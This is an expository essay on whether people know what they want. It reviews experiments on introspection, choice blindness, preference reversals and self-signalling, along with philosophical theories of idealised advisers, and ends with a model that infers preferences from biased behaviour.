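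A wrong prediction can also be useful. According to *Predictions on the go*, a study of how often people predict their own spending, people underestimate what they will spend in a week by about 30 percent, but an optimistic prediction can help them do what they want. Someone who predicts that she will spend $100 may spend $130, when she would have spent $150 without the prediction. If so, replacing her prediction with a more accurate one could change how much she spends.

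## How well do people know what they want?

The gym members were wrong about what they would do, but people can also be wrong about what they want. Suppose a woman tells an estate agent that she wants a quiet flat, and then rents one above a bar. She may have wanted to live somewhere lively all along and misdescribed her wants. She may have known that she wanted this flat but been wrong about why, believing the big windows attracted her when it was the music. Or she may have had no settled want, and would have taken a different flat if the agent had shown her the same ones in another order.

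If she misdescribed a stable want, the remedy under the hypothetical-choice model is to ask what she would choose, rather than how she would describe her tastes. If she was wrong only about her reasons, she knows which of these flats she wants most, but she may misjudge the next one because she will look for big windows. If she had no settled want, predicting her choices more accurately won't help, because her choice would depend on how the flats were offered.

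### Saying one thing and doing another

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment by Stuart Valins and Alice Ray on people who were afraid of snakes. The participants looked at slides while listening to what they thought was their own heartbeat. The beat sped up when the word "shock" appeared, just before a real electric shock, but not when a snake appeared. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds without taking them for heartbeats. Yet the two groups gave similar answers when the researchers asked how frightened they were of snakes.

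In most of the comparable experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, people's behaviour changed but their reports didn't. Nisbett and Wilson also asked the researchers whether the people whose reports changed most were those whose behaviour changed most. Only three could supply the data, and all three correlations were close to zero. The evidence is limited, and a rating scale may be too coarse to pick up a small change in fear. But it supports Savage's preference for asking people what they would do rather than how they feel.

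### Giving the wrong reason

In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, 52 people in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned the pair's position, and when they suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

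Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own choices much as they would explain someone else's, by looking for a plausible cause rather than observing the actual one. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only be reporting why people usually enjoy parties, though his answer could still be right.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, don't think the stockings show this. They repeat an argument that Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller made in 1978. Shoppers usually look at things from left to right, and may prefer each new pair to the previous one unless it seems worse. If the pairs are identical, a shopper who follows this rule will choose the one furthest to the right. She is judging by quality, as she says, and position matters only because it determines the order in which she looks. Similarly, if someone views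 a different flat each day from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's, we wouldn't say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced her.

This is a good defence of the shopper's explanation, but it makes her choice less informative about her wants, because she would have chosen a different pair if we had rearranged the pairs. Savage's test for indifference might not have revealed this either, since a shopper who believed the last pair was better could have turned down a small discount on the first.

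*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that sceptics have been testing the wrong thing, because introspection is supposed to tell us about our decision-making, not its causes. This distinction defends introspection, but someone who wants to know whether she would like the next flat still needs to know what made her like this one.

An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows is harder to dismiss. Women read a woman's application to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who hadn't seen the application, guessed how such details would affect someone's judgment.

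| Rating of the applicant | Correlation between readers' reports and the real effects | Correlation between readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had affected their ratings of her intelligence, but so did the outsiders, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the real effects. Both groups were mostly wrong about the other three ratings. They seem to have relied on the same common beliefs about what impresses people.

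Each correlation is based on only five details, though, so it could easily have come out differently. Each reader also saw only one version of the application, so the researchers compared group averages and couldn't tell whether any particular reader was wrong about herself. Newell and Shanks cite later studies in which people explained or predicted their own responses better than observers could, and conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that this understates the evidence.

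Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. They added that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. So their studies show that people can be badly wrong about their reasons, but not how often.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

A Swedish group, Johansson, Hall and colleagues, used a card trick to catch individuals giving reasons that couldn't be true. They had already begun this research when they complained, in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), that psychologists constantly cited Nisbett and Wilson's work but no experimental programme was continuing it.

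In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face. Each person saw 15 pairs. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed the person the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 percent. Counting the swaps they said afterwards they had noticed raises the figure to at most 26 percent. People were no better at noticing a swap when the two women looked very different, so similarity between the faces doesn't explain the result. They did better with unlimited time to choose, but even then they immediately noticed no more than 27 percent of the swaps between dissimilar faces.

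Most people then explained the choice they hadn't made. Their explanations were as confident, detailed and emotional as those they gave for their real choices. Some praised a feature found only in the picture they were holding, so it can't have been why they chose the other one. A few gave a reason that must have come from the original choice. One person, for example, said they liked the woman's smile while holding a picture of a solemn face.

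Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swap but were too polite to complain. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, many people still miss the swap when researchers take account of attention, interest in the task and social pressure. In 2010, the same group did a version of the trick with jam and tea in a supermarket. Shoppers noticed no more than about a third of the swaps, even though some of the flavours were very different.

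It is less clear what the trick shows about wants. Someone may have preferred one face and then lost track of which it was, because nothing depended on her choice. She would probably notice if she chose one flat and got the keys to another. But in a later experiment, when Johansson and his colleagues asked people to choose again from the same pairs, people were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected if the experimenter had led them to believe they had chosen it. If a card trick can change what someone would choose, her original preference can't have been very settled.

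### When people get it right

The best recent evidence is more favourable to self-knowledge. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) describes five studies, with 1,144 participants in total, that tested whether people could report what had mattered to them in a series of choices.

In two of the studies, people made 100 choices between imaginary homes to rent. Each home had nine attributes, such as its size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The researchers assumed that people give each attribute a weight, which measures how much it matters to them. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality 0.20. One home scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen, so its total is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.555. Another scores 0.8 and 0.1, which gives 0.62, so she chooses the second. From the 100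 choices, the researchers could infer the weights that best explained them, much as von Neumann inferred utilities.

They then asked each person to report her own weights and compared the two sets. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in the other. About half of these people had considered only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when they were excluded. In a third study, people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The correlation was lower, at 0.57, but still suggests that people had some knowledge of their own weights.

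People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had used all of them or only the most important one. Between 35 and 47 percent described their method correctly, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing.

People might have inferred the weights from their own choices, as an observer would. To check this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to someone else and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were only about 0.63 for the homes and 0.32 for the films. The people who had made the choices were more accurate without being paid for accuracy, so they must have known something that the observers didn't. They may have used introspection, or useful beliefs about themselves from past experience, such as "I hate small homes". Morris and colleagues think introspection is more likely, partly because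 people with more experience of choosing homes or films weren't more accurate.

This was much better than experts had expected. The researchers described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more.

The conditions were unusually easy, however. Each flat appeared as a row of nine scores in a table, which is not how people see real flats. The choices mattered little, and the researchers had told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose. People were also describing choices they had just made, so we don't know whether they could have reported the weights they would use next year. Still, they mostly knew how much they cared about size compared with kitchens, which is a large part of knowing what one wants.

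### Two questions, two wants

Morris and colleagues asked people to choose between two options every time. If we ask about the same options in another way, people sometimes contradict their choices. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed this in 1971 with pairs of bets like these:

- The safe bet has a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1.
- The risky bet has a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2.

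The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Lichtenstein and Slovic had 173 students choose one bet from each of several such pairs and later name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the risky bet every time they had chosen the safe one.

Suppose one of these students would rather have the safe bet than the risky one, but would sell the safe bet for $3.80 and the risky bet for $6. Then she would rather have the risky bet than $5, because $5 is less than her price for it, and she would rather have $5 than the safe bet, because $5 is more than her price for that. No utilities can fit these three preferences, because they form a circle, and the risky bet would need a higher utility than itself.

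Maurice's preferences among holidays were circular too, but we could remove the circle by describing his outcomes more carefully. That is harder here, because the student is considering the same two bets throughout. Knowing herself better wouldn't help either, because she might correctly predict which bet she would choose and what price she would ask for each, and still not know which she wants more.

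According to most explanations, the reversals come from how people price the bets. When people name a price, they seem to start from the amount they could win and lower it too little to allow for the chance of losing. When they choose between the bets, they pay more attention to that chance. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman estimated that overpricing the risky bet accounted by itself for about two-thirds of the reversals, and truly circular choices for only about a tenth.

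A supporter of the hypothetical-choice model could therefore ignore prices and ask people only to choose. This would remove most of the contradictions, but selling is also something people do. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment with real money in 1979, hoping to discredit it, but the reversals remained. Von Neumann's method has a similar weakness, because a person who adjusts the chance of coffee until it is as good as tea is doing much the same as someone setting a price, but with a probability instead of an amount of money. We might get a different utility for tea if we asked her to adjust something else.

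The student could re-examine her preferences, as Savage did with his own circular ones, but she can't tell from her choices which preference to give up. If she decides that her price was silly, she may have discovered what she wanted all along, or she may only now have made up her mind. The problem is limited, though, since Lichtenstein and Slovic used bets of nearly equal value. If both bets paid $16, nobody would have trouble choosing the one with a 99 percent chance of winning.

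### Choosing something other than happiness

In 2012, the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones published surveys that compared what people thought would make them happier with what they thought they would choose. In one example, people considered a job that paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and another that paid $140,000 but left time for only six.

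In 83 percent of cases, people expected to choose the option they thought would make them happier. The exceptions were systematic. In the choice between jobs, for example, more people said they would take the higher salary than thought it would make them happier. Across the surveys, people's choices also depended on whether they expected an option to give them a sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status or a happier family.

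Unlike Lichtenstein and Slovic's students, these people weren't contradicting themselves. Someone can want the better-paid job for her children's sake, knowing that it will make her tired and miserable, just as the soldier wanted to save her comrades. But some people may have chosen the salary out of habit and would regret it. The surveys don't separate these people from the devoted parents, or show whether either prediction was correct, since nobody took the jobs. They show that asking "Would this make me happier?" is a fairly good way for someone to find out what she would choose, though the answer is wrong about one time in six.

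### Learning what one wants from what one does

In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychologist Daryl Bem developed self-perception theory, which covers cases like that of the woman who learned from her third coffee how much she liked it. According to the theory, when our feelings are weak or unclear, we work out our attitudes much as an observer would, from what we did and the circumstances in which we did it. For example, if we did something and nobody made us do it, we conclude that we wanted to.

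Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment that Bem published with Keith McConnell in 1970. Students wrote an essay against their own opinion. Those who believed they could have refused moved towards the opinion they had defended. When Bem and McConnell asked what they had thought a week earlier, before writing the essay, these students said they had already held their new opinion. Other students, whose opinions hadn't changed, remembered their earlier answers correctly.

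The students who wrote freely thought they were reporting an old opinion, but they had acquired a new one. The psychologist Leon Festinger would have said their opinion changed after they wrote because they were uncomfortable having argued for something they didn't believe, whereas Bem thought they simply inferred the new opinion from their behaviour.

In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Nisbett found that rewarding children for something they enjoy can make them do it less later. They promised some nursery-school children a certificate for drawing with felt-tip pens, which the children already enjoyed. A week or two later, these children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who hadn't expected a reward. If Bem is right, they had concluded that they drew to get the certificate.

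This makes it hard to say whether people discover their wants or create them. The woman with the third coffee might have liked coffee all along, in which case her order is evidence of a liking she already had. Or she might have ordered it because the waiter was hovering, then decided that she must love coffee and started drinking more. She would probably describe both cases the same way.

### Acting for the sake of good news

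If we learn about ourselves from our acts, we may be tempted to act in ways that suggest something pleasant about ourselves. George Quattrone and Tversky tested this in 1984. They asked 38 students to keep an arm in very cold water for as long as they could bear, exercise briefly, and then put the arm in the water again. Before the second attempt, they told the students that there are two types of heart, one of which goes with a longer and healthier life. They also told half the students that people with the healthier type can bear cold water for longer after exercise, and told the other half that such people can bear it for less time.

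Keeping an arm in water can't change the type of heart a person has, yet 27 of the 38 students changed their times in the direction that indicated the healthier type. Only nine of the 38 admitted trying to change their times. Of the 29 who denied it, 20 concluded that they had the healthier heart, compared with only two of the nine who admitted it.

This is a real version of the smoking lesion, and the students acted as Nora would under evidential decision theory. The difference between those who admitted it and those who denied it also fits the tickle defence. A student who knew she was keeping her arm in the water to get good news could no longer treat the result as news about her heart, so she could take comfort from it only if she didn't know her own motive.

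The economists Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec described such behaviour with a model of self-signalling, in which acts are signals that people send to themselves. The total utility of an act, x, has two parts:

total utility of x = u(x) + λ × E[v | x]

Here u(x) is the utility of the act x and its ordinary consequences, and v is how much a person would like to learn that she is of a certain type. E[v | x] is the average of v over the types she might be, weighted by their probabilities given that she does x, and λ measures how much she cares about news of her type. The second part works like Jeffrey's rule for the utility of news, but it covers only news about herself.

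Suppose someone asks Clara for $20 for charity, and she thinks she is equally likely to be generous or not. Giving has a utility of −1 for her if she is generous and −6 if she isn't, and refusing has a utility of 0. Learning that she is generous would be worth 10, learning that she isn't would be worth 0, and λ is 0.4. If only generous people give, then giving is conclusive evidence of generosity, and the news adds 0.4 × 10 = 4. Giving then has a total utility of −1 + 4 = 3 if she is generous and −6 + 4 = −2 if she isn't, while refusing has a total of 0 either way. So she gives if and only if she is generous, which makes giving conclusive evidence, as we assumed. Like Demski's robots, she acts on wants that she doesn't know she has.

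If Clara cared twice as much about the news, so that λ was 0.8, she would be tempted to give even if she wasn't generous, since −6 + 8 = 2. But if all ungenerous people gave too, giving would no longer be evidence of generosity. So they give just often enough that giving and refusing are equally good for them. If p is the probability that someone who gives is generous, then −6 + 8p = 0, so p = 0.75. Since the two types are equally common, ungenerous people must give a third of the time. Giving is therefore weaker evidence of generosity when people care more about being generous.

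The model also shows why a single choice can be misleading. Even if Clara is generous, she wouldn't give the $20 if she learned nothing about herself from it, because giving lowers u(x) by 1. The hypothetical-choice model correctly implies that she wants to give, but part of what she wants is to think well of herself. Imaginary gifts may be worse evidence, because they cost nothing. If Clara enjoys the good news about herself without taking that into account, she will say that she would give whether or not she is generous. This could be one reason so many students predicted that they would buy a daffodil.

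Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole have a different explanation of how people can signal to themselves. In their models, a person has a fairly good idea of her motives when she acts, but later she remembers the act better than the motives. A smoker who refuses a cigarette today will remember next month that she was able to refuse. If she gives in, she may later take this as proof that she has no willpower, and stop trying. So she has a reason to refuse even one harmless cigarette, and to follow a strict rule such as never smoking again. An observer might conclude that she hates cigarettes, when she actually loves them and is worried about her opinion of herself.

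### Adopting the goals of an imaginary agent

People may also form new wants, besides learning or signalling the ones they have. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing online as tsvibt (2022), suggests in *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* that people acquire many of their values by treating their past behaviour as if it came from a coherent agent. They in effect ask what such an agent would have been trying to do, then adopt that goal and pursue it more consistently than before.

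The process could start with instincts. Infants take a special interest in snakes without clearly being afraid of them, but perhaps 40 percent of adults say they are afraid. Benson-Tilsen suggests that a child might notice this interest, take it as a sign that snakes are important, guess that they are dangerous and begin to avoid them. The child would then interpret this avoidance too, so the process can repeat.

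If Benson-Tilsen is right, people form beliefs about what they want and then change their wants to match. This would make them very different from a self-knowing agent, whose utilities only record what it already wants.

Much of his evidence is indirect. He points out that Bem's theory is similar, and that people tend to overspend on projects they have already put money into, perhaps because they take the earlier spending as a sign that the project matters to them. He also cites the finding that people are more likely to do a large favour for a cause after doing a small one. In the original experiment, published by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser in 1966, about 17 percent of householders agreed to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving in front of their homes. Among those who had earlier agreed to display a small sign about safe driving, 76 percent agreed.

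But when the earlier request was for a different cause, nearly half still agreed to the large sign. These people had done nothing for road safety, so they may have concluded that they were the sort of people who support good causes, or just that they were helpful to strangers. The same act can suggest many different goals, and Benson-Tilsen admits that he hasn't said how people choose between them. He asks, for example, why a child fascinated by snakes wouldn't conclude that they are good to eat. He also mentions research in which people who had done something good felt free to behave worse afterwards, which is the opposite of what we would expect from his hypothesis.

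Most of Benson-Tilsen's examples have other explanations. People might imitate others, get better at pursuing goals they already had, or behave consistently to impress their neighbours. He proposes testing his hypothesis against the last of these by checking whether people still act on a value when nobody is watching. They should if they have really adopted it, though they might also do so because they fear being found out.

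Benson-Tilsen ends by asking whether the hypothesis makes any concrete predictions. One reader suggested that, if it is right, people should rarely pursue a complicated goal that doesn't fit their past behaviour and that they haven't seen anyone else pursue. The reader offered Christopher Thomas Knight, who went to live alone in the woods, as a possible counterexample. Courtship seemed less promising, because people could be imitating others, and Benson-Tilsen replied that someone's first courtship might grow out of simpler feelings, such as enjoying a person's company. It is hard to think of a goal that couldn't be traced back to earlier behaviour in this way, so for now the hypothesis is a suggestion with little evidence behind it.

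If it is partly true, however, accidents can turn into wants. The woman who rented the flat above the bar may have taken it only because the letting agent showed it to her last. After a few months, she might conclude that she must like noise, start spending evenings in the bar, and turn down a quiet flat. By then she would correctly believe that she wanted to live somewhere lively, but she might also mistakenly believe that this was why she had moved in.

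## Can a person's real wants be worked out by correcting for mistakes?

The woman in the flat above the bar may have taken it only because she saw it last, and the gym members paid monthly because they expected to exercise more than they did. We could instead ask what these people would have chosen without such mistakes. Philosophers call this idealisation, which means defining a person's wants by what an improved version of that person would want or choose. This still relies on hypothetical choices, but the improved person doesn't exist, so we have to work out both what that person would be like and what they would choose.

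### Wanting with all the facts

A thirsty woman wants to drink the liquid in her glass, which she thinks is water. If she learned that it was poison, she would stop wanting to drink it. Loeb uses examples like this in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) to explain why it seems obvious that our wants improve when we learn more. Richard Brandt, whose definition of wanting we met earlier, built a theory on this idea in 1979. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly thinks about all the relevant facts.

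Shemmer (2011) explains in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* how such theories became more complicated. The simplest version says that something is good for me if I would desire it when fully informed about it. But I can know all about two films and still not know which to see unless I also know how each would affect me, so my informed self must have experienced the options. She must also be clever enough to understand what she has learned. By then she may be very unlike me. If I am a labourer with little education, and my informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems, her desire to tackle a hard problem has little to do with what is good for me.

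A fully informed person would also lack some wants that the rest of us should have. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an online essay about whether an AI system could work out what people would want, gives the example of someone who is going to the cinema and should look up when the film starts. A fully informed version of her would already know the time, so that version would have no desire to look it up.

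Peter Railton's 1986 solution was to treat the informed person as an adviser. On his theory, what is good for someone is what he would want his actual self to want if he were "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no errors of reasoning. The informed filmgoer doesn't want to look up the time, but she wants her actual self to do so.

Railton's theory is about what is good for a person, which may be narrower than what she wants. In *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, Barrett (2025) discusses someone who meets a sick stranger on a train and wants him to recover. She might still want this if she had more information, but his recovery doesn't seem to benefit her. Barrett suggests counting only what people want for their own sake. We don't need this restriction to work out what she wants, since she wants the stranger to recover whether or not it benefits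 her.

### Why should information matter?

If my watch might be slow, I have a reason to change the battery, because the time doesn't depend on my watch. David Enoch argued in 2005 that people who define what is good for us by our wants have no such reason to improve those wants. If an option is good for me only because I want it, there is no independent fact that my present wants could get wrong.

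Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies with the example of a test to find out which ice cream someone likes best. We might clean her palate between flavours and make sure the first doesn't taste of toothpaste. We can see that these steps improve the test without knowing her favourite in advance, because they help her find out how each ice cream tastes. Information similarly helps people learn what each option would be like. If someone wants something only because she has a false idea of it, Sobel thinks that in a sense she doesn't want it at all.

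This answers Enoch well and gives "what she really wants" a fairly clear meaning. Like the rule in decision theory that an outcome's description must include everything the agent cares about, it implies that the thirsty woman was not choosing poison.

Her case is easy because she wanted to quench her thirst all along, and the information corrects only her choice of means. Sobel reports that Donald Hubin would appeal only to what people already want for its own sake, and would treat someone's disappointment at getting what she asked for as a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. Sobel goes further and allows information to change what we want for its own sake. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though she would love it if she tried it.

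Information of this kind can create wants that we would rather not have. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* points out that a version of him who was addicted to heroin would think heroin a great idea, but that this is no reason to give him any. Many addicts know about the misery of addiction and want the drug anyway, which weakens the reply Sobel could make that an informed person would know about that misery too. So a perfect forecast of an experience that would change what someone wants doesn't settle whether the new want is the real one.

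### Comparing whole lives

Large decisions, such as whether to have children, require someone to compare very different lives. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, says we imagine doing this from a bird's-eye view that takes in how each life would look to the person living it. She doubts that anyone could occupy that position. In his review, Norlin (1995) contrasts comparing lives with comparing ice creams. Trying liquorice ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, so she can go on to try peach. But someone comparing a life of sympathy for others with a life of stubborn insensitivity would need to be a different sort of person to appreciate each. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

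Sobel made a similar objection in 1994. An adviser who remembered many first kisses couldn't experience a first kiss as someone who had never been kissed. She might forget each life before living the next and get all her memories back at the end, but remembering a life as one of thousands is very different from living it, and Sobel thought the process might drive her mad. She might also decide that her actual self would be better off dead, much as we might think of our own lives after a severe brain injury. He also pointed out that what an informed person prefers may change with age, so each of us would have many advisers who disagree.

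*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests a parliament of advisers, each informed in a different way, who vote and bargain over what the actual person should do. No adviser has to live through every life, so none needs to forget anything. This avoids most of Sobel's problems, but voting adds one of its own. Suppose three advisers rank three careers as follows:

- The first prefers teaching to law, and law to music.
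- The second prefers law to music, and music to teaching.
- The third prefers music to teaching, and teaching to law.

Two of the three advisers prefer teaching to law, two prefer law to music, and two prefer music to teaching. The majority's preferences form a circle, so no utilities can represent them, even though each adviser is consistent. Bargaining might break the circle, but the result would depend on the rules for bargaining as well as on what the person wants. According to the essay itself, choosing members at random could fill the parliament with insane advisers if most of the possible lives would drive the person insane.

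A more modest reply is to expect less of the adviser. Gwern's online summary of the debate, *Against Utilitarianism*, argues that Sobel's objections depend on requiring an adviser who never makes a mistake. Stephen Campbell, whom Gwern discusses, thinks a ranking of lives need only be roughly accurate, as our everyday judgments are. Norlin similarly says that Rosati's arguments apply only to advisers who know *everything* about their options, not to people who know as much as they can.

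These replies work well for ordinary choices. The woman looking for a flat could learn how noisy each one is on a Saturday night without becoming a different person. But they give up the claim that there is a single, complete ranking of everything a person might do with her life. They also leave open how much information is enough. She might prefer one flat after a single visit and the other after a week in each. Adding more information may not help, because our limitations may play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value", as Sobel suggests (quoted in Murphy 1999).

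### Why should anyone listen to the adviser?

Suppose a woman often tells her friends about their faults and doesn't notice that this hurts them. An adviser who fully understood her situation would have to feel some sympathy for the friends, and might want her to be gentler. But if the woman has no such sympathy, she may not care what the adviser wants. Rosati thinks what is good for someone must connect with what she cares about. Norlin compares the woman to a person who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would order chocolate pie.

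Beaulieu (1997) answers a related argument by Rosati by counting people's ideals among their motivations. If the blunt woman would like to be a kinder person, she already has a reason to take the advice. But if she has no such ideal, this doesn't help, and the adviser seems to be changing her wants rather than discovering them.

Shemmer also objects that knowing all the facts doesn't make an adviser kind. A man may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often because he likes a clean path, not because cleaning is good for the neighbour. An adviser might likewise want leisure for herself and hard work for her actual self. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but being benevolent means trying to promote someone else's good, and a person's good is what the theory was supposed to define.

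Shemmer also describes an adviser who learns all the facts and converts to a religion, which the facts permit but don't require. The adviser wants his actual self to convert too, but the actual self has no reason to, even if he hears about the advice. To rule out such cases, Shemmer requires that the adviser be able in principle to justify the advice to someone the actual person has reason to trust. He concludes that Railton's theory is coherent only when read with this requirement, and that, read this way, it doesn't match our ordinary idea of what is good for a person. The conversion also raises a problem for using the theory to find a person's real wants, because two equally informed and rational versions of him could want different things.

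### Could an adviser know everything?

Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, argues that an all-knowing, perfectly rational agent is impossible. His argument uses a distinction between two ways of knowing what one will do. I may know that I will mow the lawn because I have decided to, or because an infallible oracle has told me so. If I know it from the oracle, Baker thinks it would be irrational to go on wondering whether to mow the lawn. After some refinements, the argument is as follows:

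1. An agent that is certain it will do something, on grounds other than its own deliberation, can't rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
2. For any perfectly rational agent, there is some act that it can deliberate about.
3. An all-knowing agent is certain of everything it will do, on grounds other than its own deliberation.
4. So no agent is both all-knowing and perfectly rational.

This is another version of the claim that deliberation excludes prediction, and we can question it in similar ways. If an ideal agent sees at once which option is best, as Hájek suggested, it doesn't need to deliberate, and the second premise is false. The hypothetical-choice model requires only an agent that would choose, whether or not it deliberates first.

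We could also keep the adviser ignorant of her own choices. Baker objects that philosophers such as Michael Smith can't do this, because they use an ideal agent to explain what anyone has reason to do. Smith can't give the agent only the relevant facts, because he uses the agent to explain which facts are relevant. Baker leaves open whether his argument affects theories like Railton's, which are only about a person's own good. It hardly affects the more modest project of working out what one person wants, since we can tell someone all about the coffee and the tea without telling her which she will take.

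### The rational agent inside

Economists correct people's choices for a more practical reason, which is to advise governments and firms on how to make people better off. Suppose Tom takes cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is at the front. Behavioural welfare economists usually treat the effect of position as a bias and look for a stable preference beneath it. Similarly, an economist might keep Ruth's utilities for health and effort but remove her present bias. She would then want to go to the gym on Friday as well as on Monday.

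Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) object in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* that this approach implicitly treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's choices. Psychologists can explain Tom's choice by describing how he notices food and how the sight of it makes him hungry, without supposing that these processes interfere with another process that ranks cake and fruit consistently.

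Removing Tom's errors also wouldn't necessarily give him a stable preference. He knows what both foods taste like, what they cost and how healthy they are. If he feels more like eating cake when it is in front of him, it is hard to see what mistake he has made. The thirsty woman, by contrast, had a false belief about the glass. It is harder to say whether present bias is a mistake. Ruth regrets staying at home, but on Friday she could say that the effort is real and that she is the one who has to make it.

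One defence of the economists is that the cafeteria manager has to put something at the front. A government that enrols workers in a pension scheme also has to set a default contribution. Neither can make that choice just by refusing to correct anybody's preferences, so they need some standard.

In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a standard that doesn't require a hidden preference. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another if he never chooses the second when both are available. If Tom always took fruit rather than liver, wherever they were on the counter, we could conclude that fruit was better for him. But he sometimes takes cake over fruit and sometimes the reverse, so the standard doesn't give the manager the ranking she needed. Bernheim and Rangel would allow us to ignore choices people make when confused about their options, but Tom isn't confused.

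The defence is right that policy needs a standard, but this doesn't show that Tom has a stable preference for the standard to match. The fruit being healthier may be a good reason for the manager to put it at the front, but it doesn't show what Tom wants. Correcting people's mistakes makes more sense where they have stable preferences. For example, the participants who chose between imaginary homes mostly gave weights that matched their choices, so we could reasonably correct someone who misread the size of a kitchen.

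### Working backwards from a walk to lunch

Another way to allow for mistakes is to infer both a person's mistakes and her wants from her behaviour. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that does this. Programs that learn what people want usually assume that people choose the best option apart from random errors. Evans and colleagues point out that such a program could misjudge what a woman wants if she smokes every day but wishes she could quit, because her smoking isn't a random error.

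They begin with a model of how people choose. The probability that someone performs an act is proportional to

e^(α × expected utility of the act),

where e is about 2.718 and α (alpha) measures how reliably she picks better options. If α is 0, she chooses at random. If α is 2, an act whose expected utility is higher by 1 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

The model also includes false beliefs and a form of present bias in which an outcome counts for less the longer it is delayed. In the simplest version, a person divides an outcome's utility by 1 plus the delay. If the delay is measured in days, $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55, so she would rather have $100 now. But if both payments are a month away, she would rather wait the extra day, because $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32 = 3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31 = 3.23.

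Their main example is Alice, who sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but turns into a doughnut shop on the way. The shop has another branch closer to where she started, so if she had wanted a doughnut all along, she should have gone there. In a simplified version, the closer branch is 3 minutes away in another direction, the branch on her route is 4 minutes away, and the cafe is 6 minutes away. A doughnut has a utility of 10, and Alice divides each utility by 1 plus the delay in minutes.

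At the start, the closer doughnut is worth 10/4 = 2.5 to her and the cafe is worth its utility divided by 7. Since she sets off for the cafe, its utility must be more than 17.5. Three minutes later, she is 1 minute from a doughnut and 3 minutes from the cafe, so the doughnut is worth 10/2 = 5 and the cafe is worth its utility divided by 4. Since she turns off for the doughnut, the cafe's utility must be less than 20. So if Alice is naive about her bias and makes no random errors, she wants lunch at the cafe more than a doughnut, but less than twice as much on this scale.

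Alice might instead prefer doughnuts and wander at random. The program compares such explanations using Bayes' rule, which multiplies each explanation's initial probability by how likely the behaviour would be if that explanation were true. Suppose random wandering has an initial probability of 0.8 and would produce Alice's route 2 percent of the time, while naive present bias has an initial probability of 0.2 and would produce it 30 percent of the time. The products are 0.016 and 0.06. Dividing the second by their sum, 0.076, raises the probability that Alice is naive to about 0.79.

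The program can also allow for several explanations at once. Suppose Beth takes a longer route to the cafe. She may be avoiding the doughnut shop because she knows she would give in, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop on that route, not knowing it was closed. One walk isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the program gives some probability to both.

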